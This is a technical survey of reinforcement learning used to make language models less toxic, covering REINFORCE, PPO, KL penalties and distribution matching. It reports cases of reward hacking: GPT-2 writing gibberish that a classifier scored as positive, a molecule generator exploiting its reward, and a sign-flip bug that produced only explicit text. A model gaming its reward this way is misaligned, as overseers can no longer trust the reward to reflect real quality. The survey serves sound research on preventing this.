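# Reinforcement learning for safer language models before ChatGPT, 2016–2022

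## Why pretrained models produced harmful text, and why researchers tried reinforcement learning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually one word at a time. Researchers build one by training a neural network on a large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. A good pretrained model can continue almost any passage fluently, including insults and slurs. From about 2016 until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several research groups used reinforcement learning to train pretrained models further, and from 2019 some of them did so to make harmful text less likely. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to take the kinds of action that earned high rewards. For a language model, the action is choosing the next word, and the reward is a score given to the resulting text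 by a written rule, a text classifier or a model of human preferences.

### Imitation as a training goal

During pretraining the network sees the beginning of a passage, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then receives the word that the writer actually used. (Most models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the model's probability for a whole passage:

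$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, also called weights, to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*(correct word). Suppose a forum post begins "You are such a", and the model gives "legend" a probability of 0.6 and "moron" 0.1. If the post continues with "legend", the loss is about 0.5. If it continues with "moron", the loss is about 2.3, and the update raises the probability of the insult. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so training treats slurs the same way as kind words.

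To generate text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. If the program imitates its training text accurately, its output will contain roughly the same share of insults as that text.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version of GPT-2, announced that February, had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep the quality up, OpenAI used only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval. But a page's popularity is a poor guide to whether its text is inoffensive. Peng, Li and colleagues point out in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) that web text includes writing by many groups with different norms and by people who offend on purpose. Fiction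 adds descriptions of harmful behavior, since stories need villains and even their heroes do violent things.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific collection of text. The model is still trained to predict the next word, and its weights shift until its output resembles the new text. In an example from OpenAI, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews let users request a review with a chosen star rating.

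### What the models produced

Researchers mostly called the problem toxicity, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or obscene text. In practice, text counted as toxic if a particular group of raters or a classifier labelled it toxic. (A classifier is a separate model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories.) Much of the research relied on Perspective API, a commercial classifier for online comments that gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the text is toxic. These tools make systematic mistakes, such as scoring harmless sentences too high when they mention a minority group, so the percentages that follow depend on the classifier as well as the text.

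The most direct early evidence that models reproduce harmful text from their training data comes from dialogue systems. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran a detector of hate speech and offensive language over four conversation datasets commonly used for training. It flagged 3.63% of the Twitter data as offensive and 0.63% as hate speech. For Reddit discussions of politics the figures were 4.50% and 2.38%, and for film scripts 2.28% and 0.66%. It flagged almost nothing in technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, once the researchers had corrected its mislabelling of "killing" a computer process as hateful.

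The group then trained two recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it, on the Twitter data and sampled replies from them. The detector flagged 4.06% of one model's replies as offensive and 3.60% of the other's, close to the 3.63% in the data. The same detector scored the replies and the data, so its errors may explain some of the match. But another result also fits the idea that the models imitated their data. When the group searched for a highly probable reply instead of drawing words at random, the offensive share fell to 0.21% and 0.48%, presumably because an insult is rarely the most likely reply even where insults are common.

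People outside the field knew a slightly different version of the problem from Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and soon withdrew after it posted racist messages. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, users deliberately fed Tay offensive phrases, poisoning the data it drew its replies from. The researchers thought GPT-2, whose training was already complete, was less exposed to poisoning and more exposed to malicious prompts.

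GPT-2 could produce harmful text from harmless prompts. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gave it sentence openings that differed only in the group they named. The medium-sized GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart and "The woman worked as" with a prostitute. It described the Black man as a pimp and the White man as a police officer, a judge and a prosecutor. Across 500 samples from the small GPT-2 for each group and type of prompt, continuations about occupations were more negative for Black people, women and gay people than for White people, men and straight people. Such text can be harmful without containing a rude word, and two popular programs for detecting positive or negative tone rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

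A year later, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produced toxic text. The researchers took sentence openings from web pages, had the small GPT-2 write 25 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 48% for non-toxic openings and 88% for toxic ones. The risk from a single continuation was much lower. If every continuation of a non-toxic opening carried the same independent risk, 48% in 25 tries would mean about 2.6% per try, though the true average is somewhat higher because openings differ in risk. Even at 2.6%, a product that answers millions of requests would produce a lot of toxic text. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, was much larger, with 175 billion parameters, but its rates were similar, at 50% and 87%.

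Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training data, where Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic. At least 63,000 of the training documents came from links posted in Reddit communities that the site later banned or restricted.

### A judgment that ordinary training cannot use

One response is to clean the training data. OpenAI had already done a little of this by excluding a list of offensive Reddit communities, yet its collection still had twice the share of toxic documents found in an independent copy. Another response is to fine-tune on clean text, which can work where enough of it exists. Peng and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because very large collections of well-behaved writing generally did not exist. Both responses rely on text that other people wrote, so neither gives the model feedback on the text it produces.

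Researchers wanted to use judgments of a model's finished text. Judging each word as it appears would confuse a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it with one that uses the same slur to insult someone.

A verdict on generated text is hard to train on because ordinary training relies on the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter moved very slightly. The gradient is easy to compute for next-word prediction, where smooth arithmetic connects the parameters to the loss. Judging generated text breaks that connection, because the program has to draw actual words before anyone can judge them. Suppose a tiny change in one parameter moves the probability of "moron" from 0.100 to 0.101. The word that the program draws either stays the same or jumps to a different one, so the score also stays the same or jumps, and neither gives a useful slope. *Hierarchical Reinforcement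 Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason why reinforcement learning is attractive for dialogue, since it doesn't need gradients to pass through the step where words are drawn.

Reinforcement learning works with the average score over many generated texts, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities even though individual scores jump. Suppose a sentence can end only in "moron", which scores 0, or "legend", which scores 1. If the probability of "moron" rises from 0.100 to 0.101, the average score falls from 0.900 to 0.899. Reinforcement learning estimates how the average changes by generating texts and scoring them, and it makes the words in high-scoring texts more likely. The scorer can be a classifier, a rule that counts question marks or a person, because the method uses only the score.

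This freedom makes learning harder. A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which words earned it, and the model has far more options at each step than a program learning an Atari game. Saleh and colleagues used a vocabulary of 20,000 words, while the Atari program chooses among a few tens of moves. A network that started by choosing words at random would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. Pretraining avoids this problem by supplying a model that already writes sentences, so reinforcement learning only has to make some of them more likely and others less likely.

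### The training loop

Nearly all the work from this period uses some version of the following loop.

1. **Prompt.** Take the opening of a text from a data set, such as a line of conversation or a passage from a novel.
2. **Sample.** Let the language model continue it, word by word. In this role researchers call the model the policy.
3. **Score.** Pass the finished text to a second model or a rule, which returns the reward.
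4. **Update.** Change the policy's weights so that words in high-scoring texts become more likely and words in low-scoring texts less so.
5. **Repeat** with the updated policy and new samples.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforcement learning to a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In its experiments on writing style, the model was given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more, and training used two million such continuations. Peng and colleagues gave a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters one sentence, cut its continuation at the first punctuation mark, and had a classifier label the result acceptable or not.

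Methods differed most in where the reward came from. Some researchers wrote rules by hand. Others used a classifier reward, the score from a model that labels text as toxic or harmless. Others trained a reward model on people's choices between texts, and using that model's scores as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which scales each change by the reward that followed. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, also limits how far one update can move the policy. Most versions add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy when its word probabilities drift from those of the original model. Without some constraint, the policy can learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of better text, so the stronger studies also asked human readers.

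### From melodies to models of the web

Pretrained models were much smaller and narrower at the start of this period than at the end. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with recurrent networks that were each trained on a single domain, either melodies from 30,000 songs or molecules written as strings of characters. The dialogue models of 2019 were still recurrent, but they were trained on conversations. Saleh and colleagues trained theirs on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat, and it used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies. With GPT-2, which used a newer type of network called a transformer, the starting model was trained on general web text. By 2021 and 2022, researchers were starting with models that had tens of billions of parameters or more.

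The purpose of reinforcement learning on text also changed, since researchers had first used it to improve quality. Ranzato and colleagues used it in 2015 to improve translations, and Li and colleagues used it in 2016, with hand-written rewards, to make a chatbot's replies less dull. *Sequence Tutor* aimed to produce melodies that were more structured and less repetitive but still varied, and it mentioned reducing bias only in its conclusion, as a possible future use. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues learned a reward from human preferences, but for programs that played games. That same year Henderson and colleagues called for reward functions that discourage unsafe behaviour in dialogue, but did not build one.

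Safety became a stated aim of the training itself in 2019. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations so that they could test them before release, citing Tay as the reason for caution. Saleh and colleagues penalised toxicity directly, which to their knowledge had not been done before in open-ended dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning safe in the real world, although they tested their method on summaries and on cheerful or descriptive prose, which had little to do with harm. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) traces the reward model from their paper through Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Askell and colleagues in 2021 to Bai and colleagues in 2022.

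| Date | Work | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Li and colleagues | Improved a pretrained dialogue model with hand-written rewards |
| November 2016 | Jaques and colleagues | Tuned models of melodies and molecules while holding them close to the original |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Learned a reward from human preferences, for games |
| November 2017 | Henderson and colleagues | Measured offensive text in dialogue data and in models trained on it |
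| July 2019 | Jaques and colleagues | Trained chatbots on users' reactions in recorded chats |
| September 2019 | Saleh and colleagues | Used a toxicity classifier as a penalty in open-ended dialogue |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Trained GPT-2 against a reward model built from human choices |
| January 2020 | Peng and colleagues | Trained GPT-2 against a classifier of social norms |
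| September 2020 | Gehman and colleagues | Released 100,000 prompts for measuring toxic output |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Continued the work on reward models for text |
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Found that reward models transfer better if they also learn to imitate the preferred text |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Built reward models on top of large pretrained language models |

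## How a reward changes the model, and what stops it drifting

Once a text has a score, the training program must use that number to adjust thousands or billions of weights. Most researchers of the period calculated these changes with the same formula from 1992. It was harder to keep the changes from ruining the model's existing ability to write.

### From a score to an update

Let $\pi_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ generates the text $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the reward for that text. Training tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(x)R(x)$ over all possible texts. The reward of a given text doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change when the weights do. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and therefore

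$$\nabla_\theta\sum_x\pi_\theta(x)R(x)=\sum_x\pi_\theta(x)R(x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Nobody could compute the sums, because there are far too many possible texts. But the last expression is an average over texts that the model itself generates, so a program can estimate it from a sample. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. With a step size $\alpha$, the update after one sampled text is

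$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R(x)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is REINFORCE, which Williams proposed in 1992. The gradient inside the sum is the same one that pretraining uses to make the correct next word more likely. REINFORCE therefore treats the model's own output as training text, and the reward sets how strongly the model learns from it. A reward of 2 gives a text's gradient twice the weight that a reward of 1 would, and a negative reward makes the words in the text less likely.

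All the words in a text get the same reward, including the harmless ones. If the model writes "You are such a moron" and receives −1, the update also makes "You" less likely. Because "You" also appears in texts that score well, this evens out over many samples, but estimates from only a few are very noisy.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, often the average reward, so that the update depends on whether a text did better or worse than expected. Suppose "legend" and "moron" are equally likely and receive rewards of 1 and 0. Without a baseline, drawing "legend" raises its raw score (the number the network converts into a probability) by 0.5, and drawing "moron" has no effect, so the average push is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing "legend" raises its score by 0.25, and drawing "moron" also raises the score of "legend" by 0.25, by making "moron" less likely. The average push is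 still 0.25, but it no longer varies between draws. In real cases some noise remains, but subtracting a baseline never biases the average, because the probabilities sum to one and $\nabla\log\pi$ therefore averages to zero.

### Limiting the size of each step

REINFORCE uses a batch of texts for one update and then needs new ones. Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain rule often changes the policy so much that it destroys what the policy had learned. Their alternative, PPO, compares each word's new probability with its probability when the program generated the batch:

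$$u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

It then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(u_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big)\big].$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, usually made with help from a second network that predicts future reward. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose a word had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.12, after which further increases gain nothing from this batch. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective only until it reached 0.08. When an update moves a word's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term,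 so clipping doesn't reduce the penalty.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. The version that took repeated steps with no limit scored −0.39, mostly because it did far worse than random on one task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the previous one scored 0.74 at its best setting.

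PPO limits how much a policy changes in each round but hardly limits how much it changes overall, because each round compares the policy with the one just before it. A word whose probability rises by 20% in each of 20 rounds ends up 38 times as likely as at the start.

### First uses on text

Researchers had trained text generators with rewards before PPO existed. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues wanted to train directly on the scores used to judge translations and summaries. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in a summary. Both count matches between finished texts, so neither gives a gradient.

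REINFORCE failed completely when it started from a randomly initialized network, so the MIXER method starts with ordinary next-word training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the ordinary loss for the earlier words. It gradually extends REINFORCE toward the start of the sentence until it covers every word. At each position, a small regression predicts the reward from the network's internal state, and REINFORCE uses that prediction as its baseline.

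MIXER raised BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22. But the gains depended partly on the choice of metric. On the headlines, ordinary training reached a BLEU of 8.16. Training MIXER on BLEU raised that score to 9.32, while training it on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80.

*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) addressed the problem of the shared reward by training a second network, the critic, to estimate the translation's final BLEU score for each candidate next word. The critic could be given the correct translation because it was used only during training. On the same German–English data, BLEU rose from 19.33 to 21.66 when the program always chose the most probable word. REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline did slightly better, at 22.24.

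Bahdanau and colleagues also noticed the model's word probabilities tended to drift towards 0 and 1. Once a model always picks the same word, it has no alternatives to compare and the gradient vanishes. Mixing in ordinary next-word training helped, though they thought the problem needed more work.

That drift follows from the objective, an average reward with no term for the original model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues observed that these methods used pretraining only to give reinforcement learning a workable start, and that the training then overwrote the original model. Overwriting it may be tolerable in translation, where a good reference covers most of the task, but a classifier for insults doesn't measure grammar or sense.

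Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one text has the highest reward, the policy with the highest average reward produces that text every time, because any probability on another text lowers the average. This would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had explored every possible text. They call the result distribution collapse, and they cite cases of lost fluency and variety in translation, summaries, stories, dialogue and computer code.

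### A frozen copy of the original model

Sequence Tutor keeps a copy of the pretrained network and never changes it. While a second network trains on the reward, the frozen copy supplies the probability that the original model would have given to each choice. With $p$ for the original and $q$ for the new policy, training maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]}{c}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

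The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the new one gives more probability to outputs that were unlikely under the original. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A larger $c$ weakens the effect of the reward and keeps the policy closer to the original. The term $-\log q$ rewards spreading probability over several choices, so the best policy under this objective no longer always produces the same output.

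The researchers trained with Q-learning instead of REINFORCE. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible next choice, and the program favours choices with high estimates. The researchers compared three variants. The simplest adds $\log p$ to the reward but omits the term that favours variety. Its ideal policy therefore always makes the same choice in the same situation, so the researchers restored some randomness when they generated melodies. Ψ-learning optimizes the full objective and builds the original model's probabilities into the estimates. G-learning has the same objective, but its network learns only a correction, which the program multiplies by the frozen copy's probabilities at every step.

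The reward for melodies came from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating short patterns called motifs. A melody lost 100 points for repeating one note excessively. The researchers then generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| Measure | Original | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
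| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps properly resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The repetition the researchers penalized most heavily disappeared. A single highest note, which earned only three points at the end of a melody, became rarer. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred melodies from all three variants to the original model's, and liked the G-learning melodies least of the three.

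The researchers also trained a network on the music rules alone, without the frozen copy in the objective. The original model assigned this network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes chosen at random from the 38 available actions. All three variants of Sequence Tutor stayed above that level through three million training steps, so they had kept some of what was learned from real songs. G-learning kept the most, which may explain why it followed the rules less well.

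Keeping the model close to a frozen copy of the original discourages strange outputs, but it does little to prevent common outputs that exploit the reward, as the experiment with molecules showed. The reward combined chemical validity with estimates of how drug-like a molecule was and how easy it would be to make. The model scored well by producing the single character "N", or a long chain of carbon atoms, until the researchers added penalties for both. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and ease of synthesis improved, but one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The model had turned to simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and the frozen copy did little to prevent this because the original model already assigned carbon a high probability.

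### The same penalty on GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues carried the idea over to GPT-2 in 2019, using PPO in place of Q-learning. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$, they subtracted the penalty directly from the score:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The penalty's average over the policy's own continuations is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so $\beta$ plays the same role as $c$ in Sequence Tutor. If the policy is eight times as likely as GPT-2 to write a continuation, the log ratio is 2.08, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty lowers that continuation's reward by about 0.21.

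The penalized score depends on the model's weights, but REINFORCE assumes that rewards don't. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so the program can treat the score as an ordinary reward.

Choosing $\beta$ was awkward, since two runs with the same value but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from GPT-2. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the distance and let the program adjust $\beta$:

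$$e=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta(1+0.1\,e).$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, the error is 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy is too close to the original, $\beta$ falls and the reward has more influence. Schulman and colleagues had used a cruder controller, which doubled or halved its penalty and measured the distance from the previous policy. Ziegler and colleagues always measured it from the same starting model, which stops small steps from adding up to a large departure. That model was GPT-2 or, for the tasks about writing style, a version of GPT-2 they had already fine-tuned on novels.

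To test the penalty, researchers removed it and trained the model against a classifier of positive reviews. The model responded to every prompt with text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. The researchers then tried a bonus for varied output, without any reference to GPT-2. The model used a few more words but still wrote gibberish, which scored just as well. Rewarding variety alone evidently didn't keep the text readable, because it lacked the original model's information about what English looks like.

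In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019), the penalty for drifting from the original model helped keep the text fluent. It also kept the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores were most reliable. People rated only the style of a continuation, so the penalty was also needed to keep continuations coherent and relevant.

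A programming mistake showed that the penalty keeps text fluent whatever kind of text is rewarded. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while learning to write text that would get the lowest ratings. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even after innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

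### What the penalized objective asks for

The objective has an exact solution. Among all possible policies, the one with the highest penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula without a derivation, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues supplied a short proof. Writing out the divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ gives

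$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the penalized reward. $\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so raising the average penalized reward is the same as reducing the divergence from $\pi^*$. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose, for example, that a model can continue a prompt in a neutral, a kind or an insulting way, with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, +1 and −1. At $\beta=1$ the formula multiplies the neutral continuation's probability by 1, the kind one's by 2.718 and the insulting one's by 0.368, which gives 0.5, 0.815 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.389, turns them into probabilities. At $\beta=0.25$ the multipliers for the kind and insulting continuations become 54.6 and 0.018.

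| | Neutral | Kind | Insulting | Average reward | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.21 nats |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0002 | 0.97 | 1.05 nats |

Insults become rare, but neutral text also falls from half of the output to 3%. Nobody had marked it as bad, but kind text scores higher. A safety team that wanted only to remove insults would therefore have unintentionally trained the model to be kind almost all the time. We can measure the loss of variety by the number of equally likely options that would be as unpredictable as the model's choice. This number falls from 2.8 for the original model to 2.3 at $\beta=1$ and 1.1 at $\beta=0.25$.

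The formula preserves variety among texts with exactly the same reward, since it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If one kind reply starts out twice as likely as another with the same reward, it stays twice as likely. But classifiers and reward models give scores with many decimal places, and a small $\beta$ magnifies tiny differences. In one summarization experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta=0.03$ with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At the optimum for that setting, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies a summary's probability relative to its rival's by about 28.

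Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on the review classifier, where they could estimate the best achievable reward by reweighting many continuations generated by the original model. After two million training samples, the policy's reward was still clearly below the best possible at its distance from GPT-2, though longer training closed most of the gap.

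Any text the original model could have written keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, provided its reward is finite. In the example at $\beta=0.25$, about one continuation in 4,600 is still an insult. Making $\beta$ smaller lowers that rate but also removes more variety.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the original model as the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence and the ideal policy as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that adjusts a model until it approximates a posterior too complicated to use directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which restates the proof, notes that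 the equivalence was already known in control theory.

On this reading, the penalty supplies the prior, so it is more than a patch to keep reinforcement learning under control. The reading also separates two decisions that the training loop combines: which distribution of texts to target and how to approximate it. If a trained model still produces insults, the target may have allowed them because the reward was wrong or $\beta$ was too large, or training may have failed to reach a good target. Longer training can help only in the second case. Researchers can also approximate a target without training, for example by generating several texts and discarding the unacceptable ones.

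Korbak, Perez and Buckley doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for the job. They argue that the divergence term is what makes the training work, because maximizing reward without it ruins the model, while methods that minimize a divergence without maximizing reward work well. Their argument is persuasive about why the models stay fluent, but they concede that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't make the reward more accurate or explain why Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

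According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the original. At a given distance, the penalty can raise the reward model's score without improving the true quality that the score stands for. This suggests that the distance matters more than the method used to limit it. It is consistent with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues saw, since early stopping also keeps the policy near the original.

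### Choosing the target distribution first

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already built a method around an explicit target distribution. The researcher states conditions that the output should meet, and the target is the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If every text must pass a yes-or-no test, failing texts get a probability of zero and all the others keep their relative probabilities.

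Banning insults in the three continuations above gives neutral text a probability of 0.625 and kind text 0.375. The divergence from the original is 0.22 nats, almost the same as with the reward at $\beta=1$. The ban removes every insult and keeps the ratio of neutral to kind text unchanged, whereas the reward left 5% insults and shifted the model towards kind text. Much of the difference comes from the reward of +1 for kindness, which used part of the allowed change to make kind text more likely instead of removing insults.

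Describing the target is much easier than building a model that samples from it. Khalifa and colleagues trained a policy to approximate the target with an update that resembles REINFORCE. The update weights each text by its probability under the target (up to a constant) divided by its probability under the model that generated it, so texts that this model produces too rarely get large weights. As the policy improves, it replaces that model as the source of training samples.

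"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" describes 17 experiments that trained GPT-2 to produce particular words, topics or tones. They compared the paper's method with plain REINFORCE and with the method of Ziegler and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty. When the goal was very positive text, REINFORCE produced strings like "beautiful beautiful quality production quality". The model trained with the KL penalty wrote fluent English but repeated itself across samples. Out of 10,000 texts, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 were a second stock sentence.

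The penalized optimum can't explain that repetition. The reward was either 1 or 0, so at the optimum all the positive sentences would have kept their relative probabilities. The run must have settled on a few safe sentences well before reaching the optimum, and Khalifa and colleagues did find this method much less stable than their own. A KL penalty in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model's output will be varied. Khalifa and colleagues' method kept the output varied, but some texts still failed the test at the end of training.

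A target distribution can also express goals that no score for a single text can capture. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. No single biography is wrong for being about a man, so there is nothing obvious to penalize. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50% women across the model's output and reached about 36%. In another experiment, they tried to raise the share of biographies about science from 1.5% to 40% and reached about 20%.

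Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues later connected the two approaches. They showed that training with a KL penalty already amounts to matching a distribution, which $r$ and $\beta$ define indirectly. They also found that the method of Khalifa and colleagues has the same problem with noisy gradients as REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline, as reinforcement learning had long done to reduce this noise, made the method more stable and let it learn from fewer samples.

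### Whether current training keeps the penalty

The penalty was still in common use in 2026, though researchers no longer treated it as always essential. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes training on human preferences with a learned reward, PPO and a KL penalty towards a reference model, the same combination Ziegler and colleagues used. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) says that staying close to a reference policy is beneficial in many applications.

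GRPO, a popular newer algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the network that predicts rewards. Instead, it generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The version in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) starts from a reference model and penalizes distance from it throughout training.

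The case for dropping the penalty comes from training models to reason. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compares training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With GRPO, average accuracy over five tests was 53.37% with the penalty and 53.97% without. When the paper's own reward was added, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.13% to 53.31%. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the model apparently didn't drift far from its starting point in either case. Nonsense may also be less likely to score well when the reward is for correct answers than when it comes from a classifier of tone.

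Long training runs seem to need more care. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty to prevent instability and a collapse in variety, but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer one. This gives the policy room to learn new behaviour by moving far from the original model in stages, but it gives up some of the protection that a permanently frozen copy provides.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when the only reward came at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to the policy that had generated the latest batch. The result supports limiting the size of each update, as PPO does, but it isn't evidence about whether a model should stay close to its pretrained version.

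## Rewards for chatbots: written rules, users' reactions and a toxicity classifier

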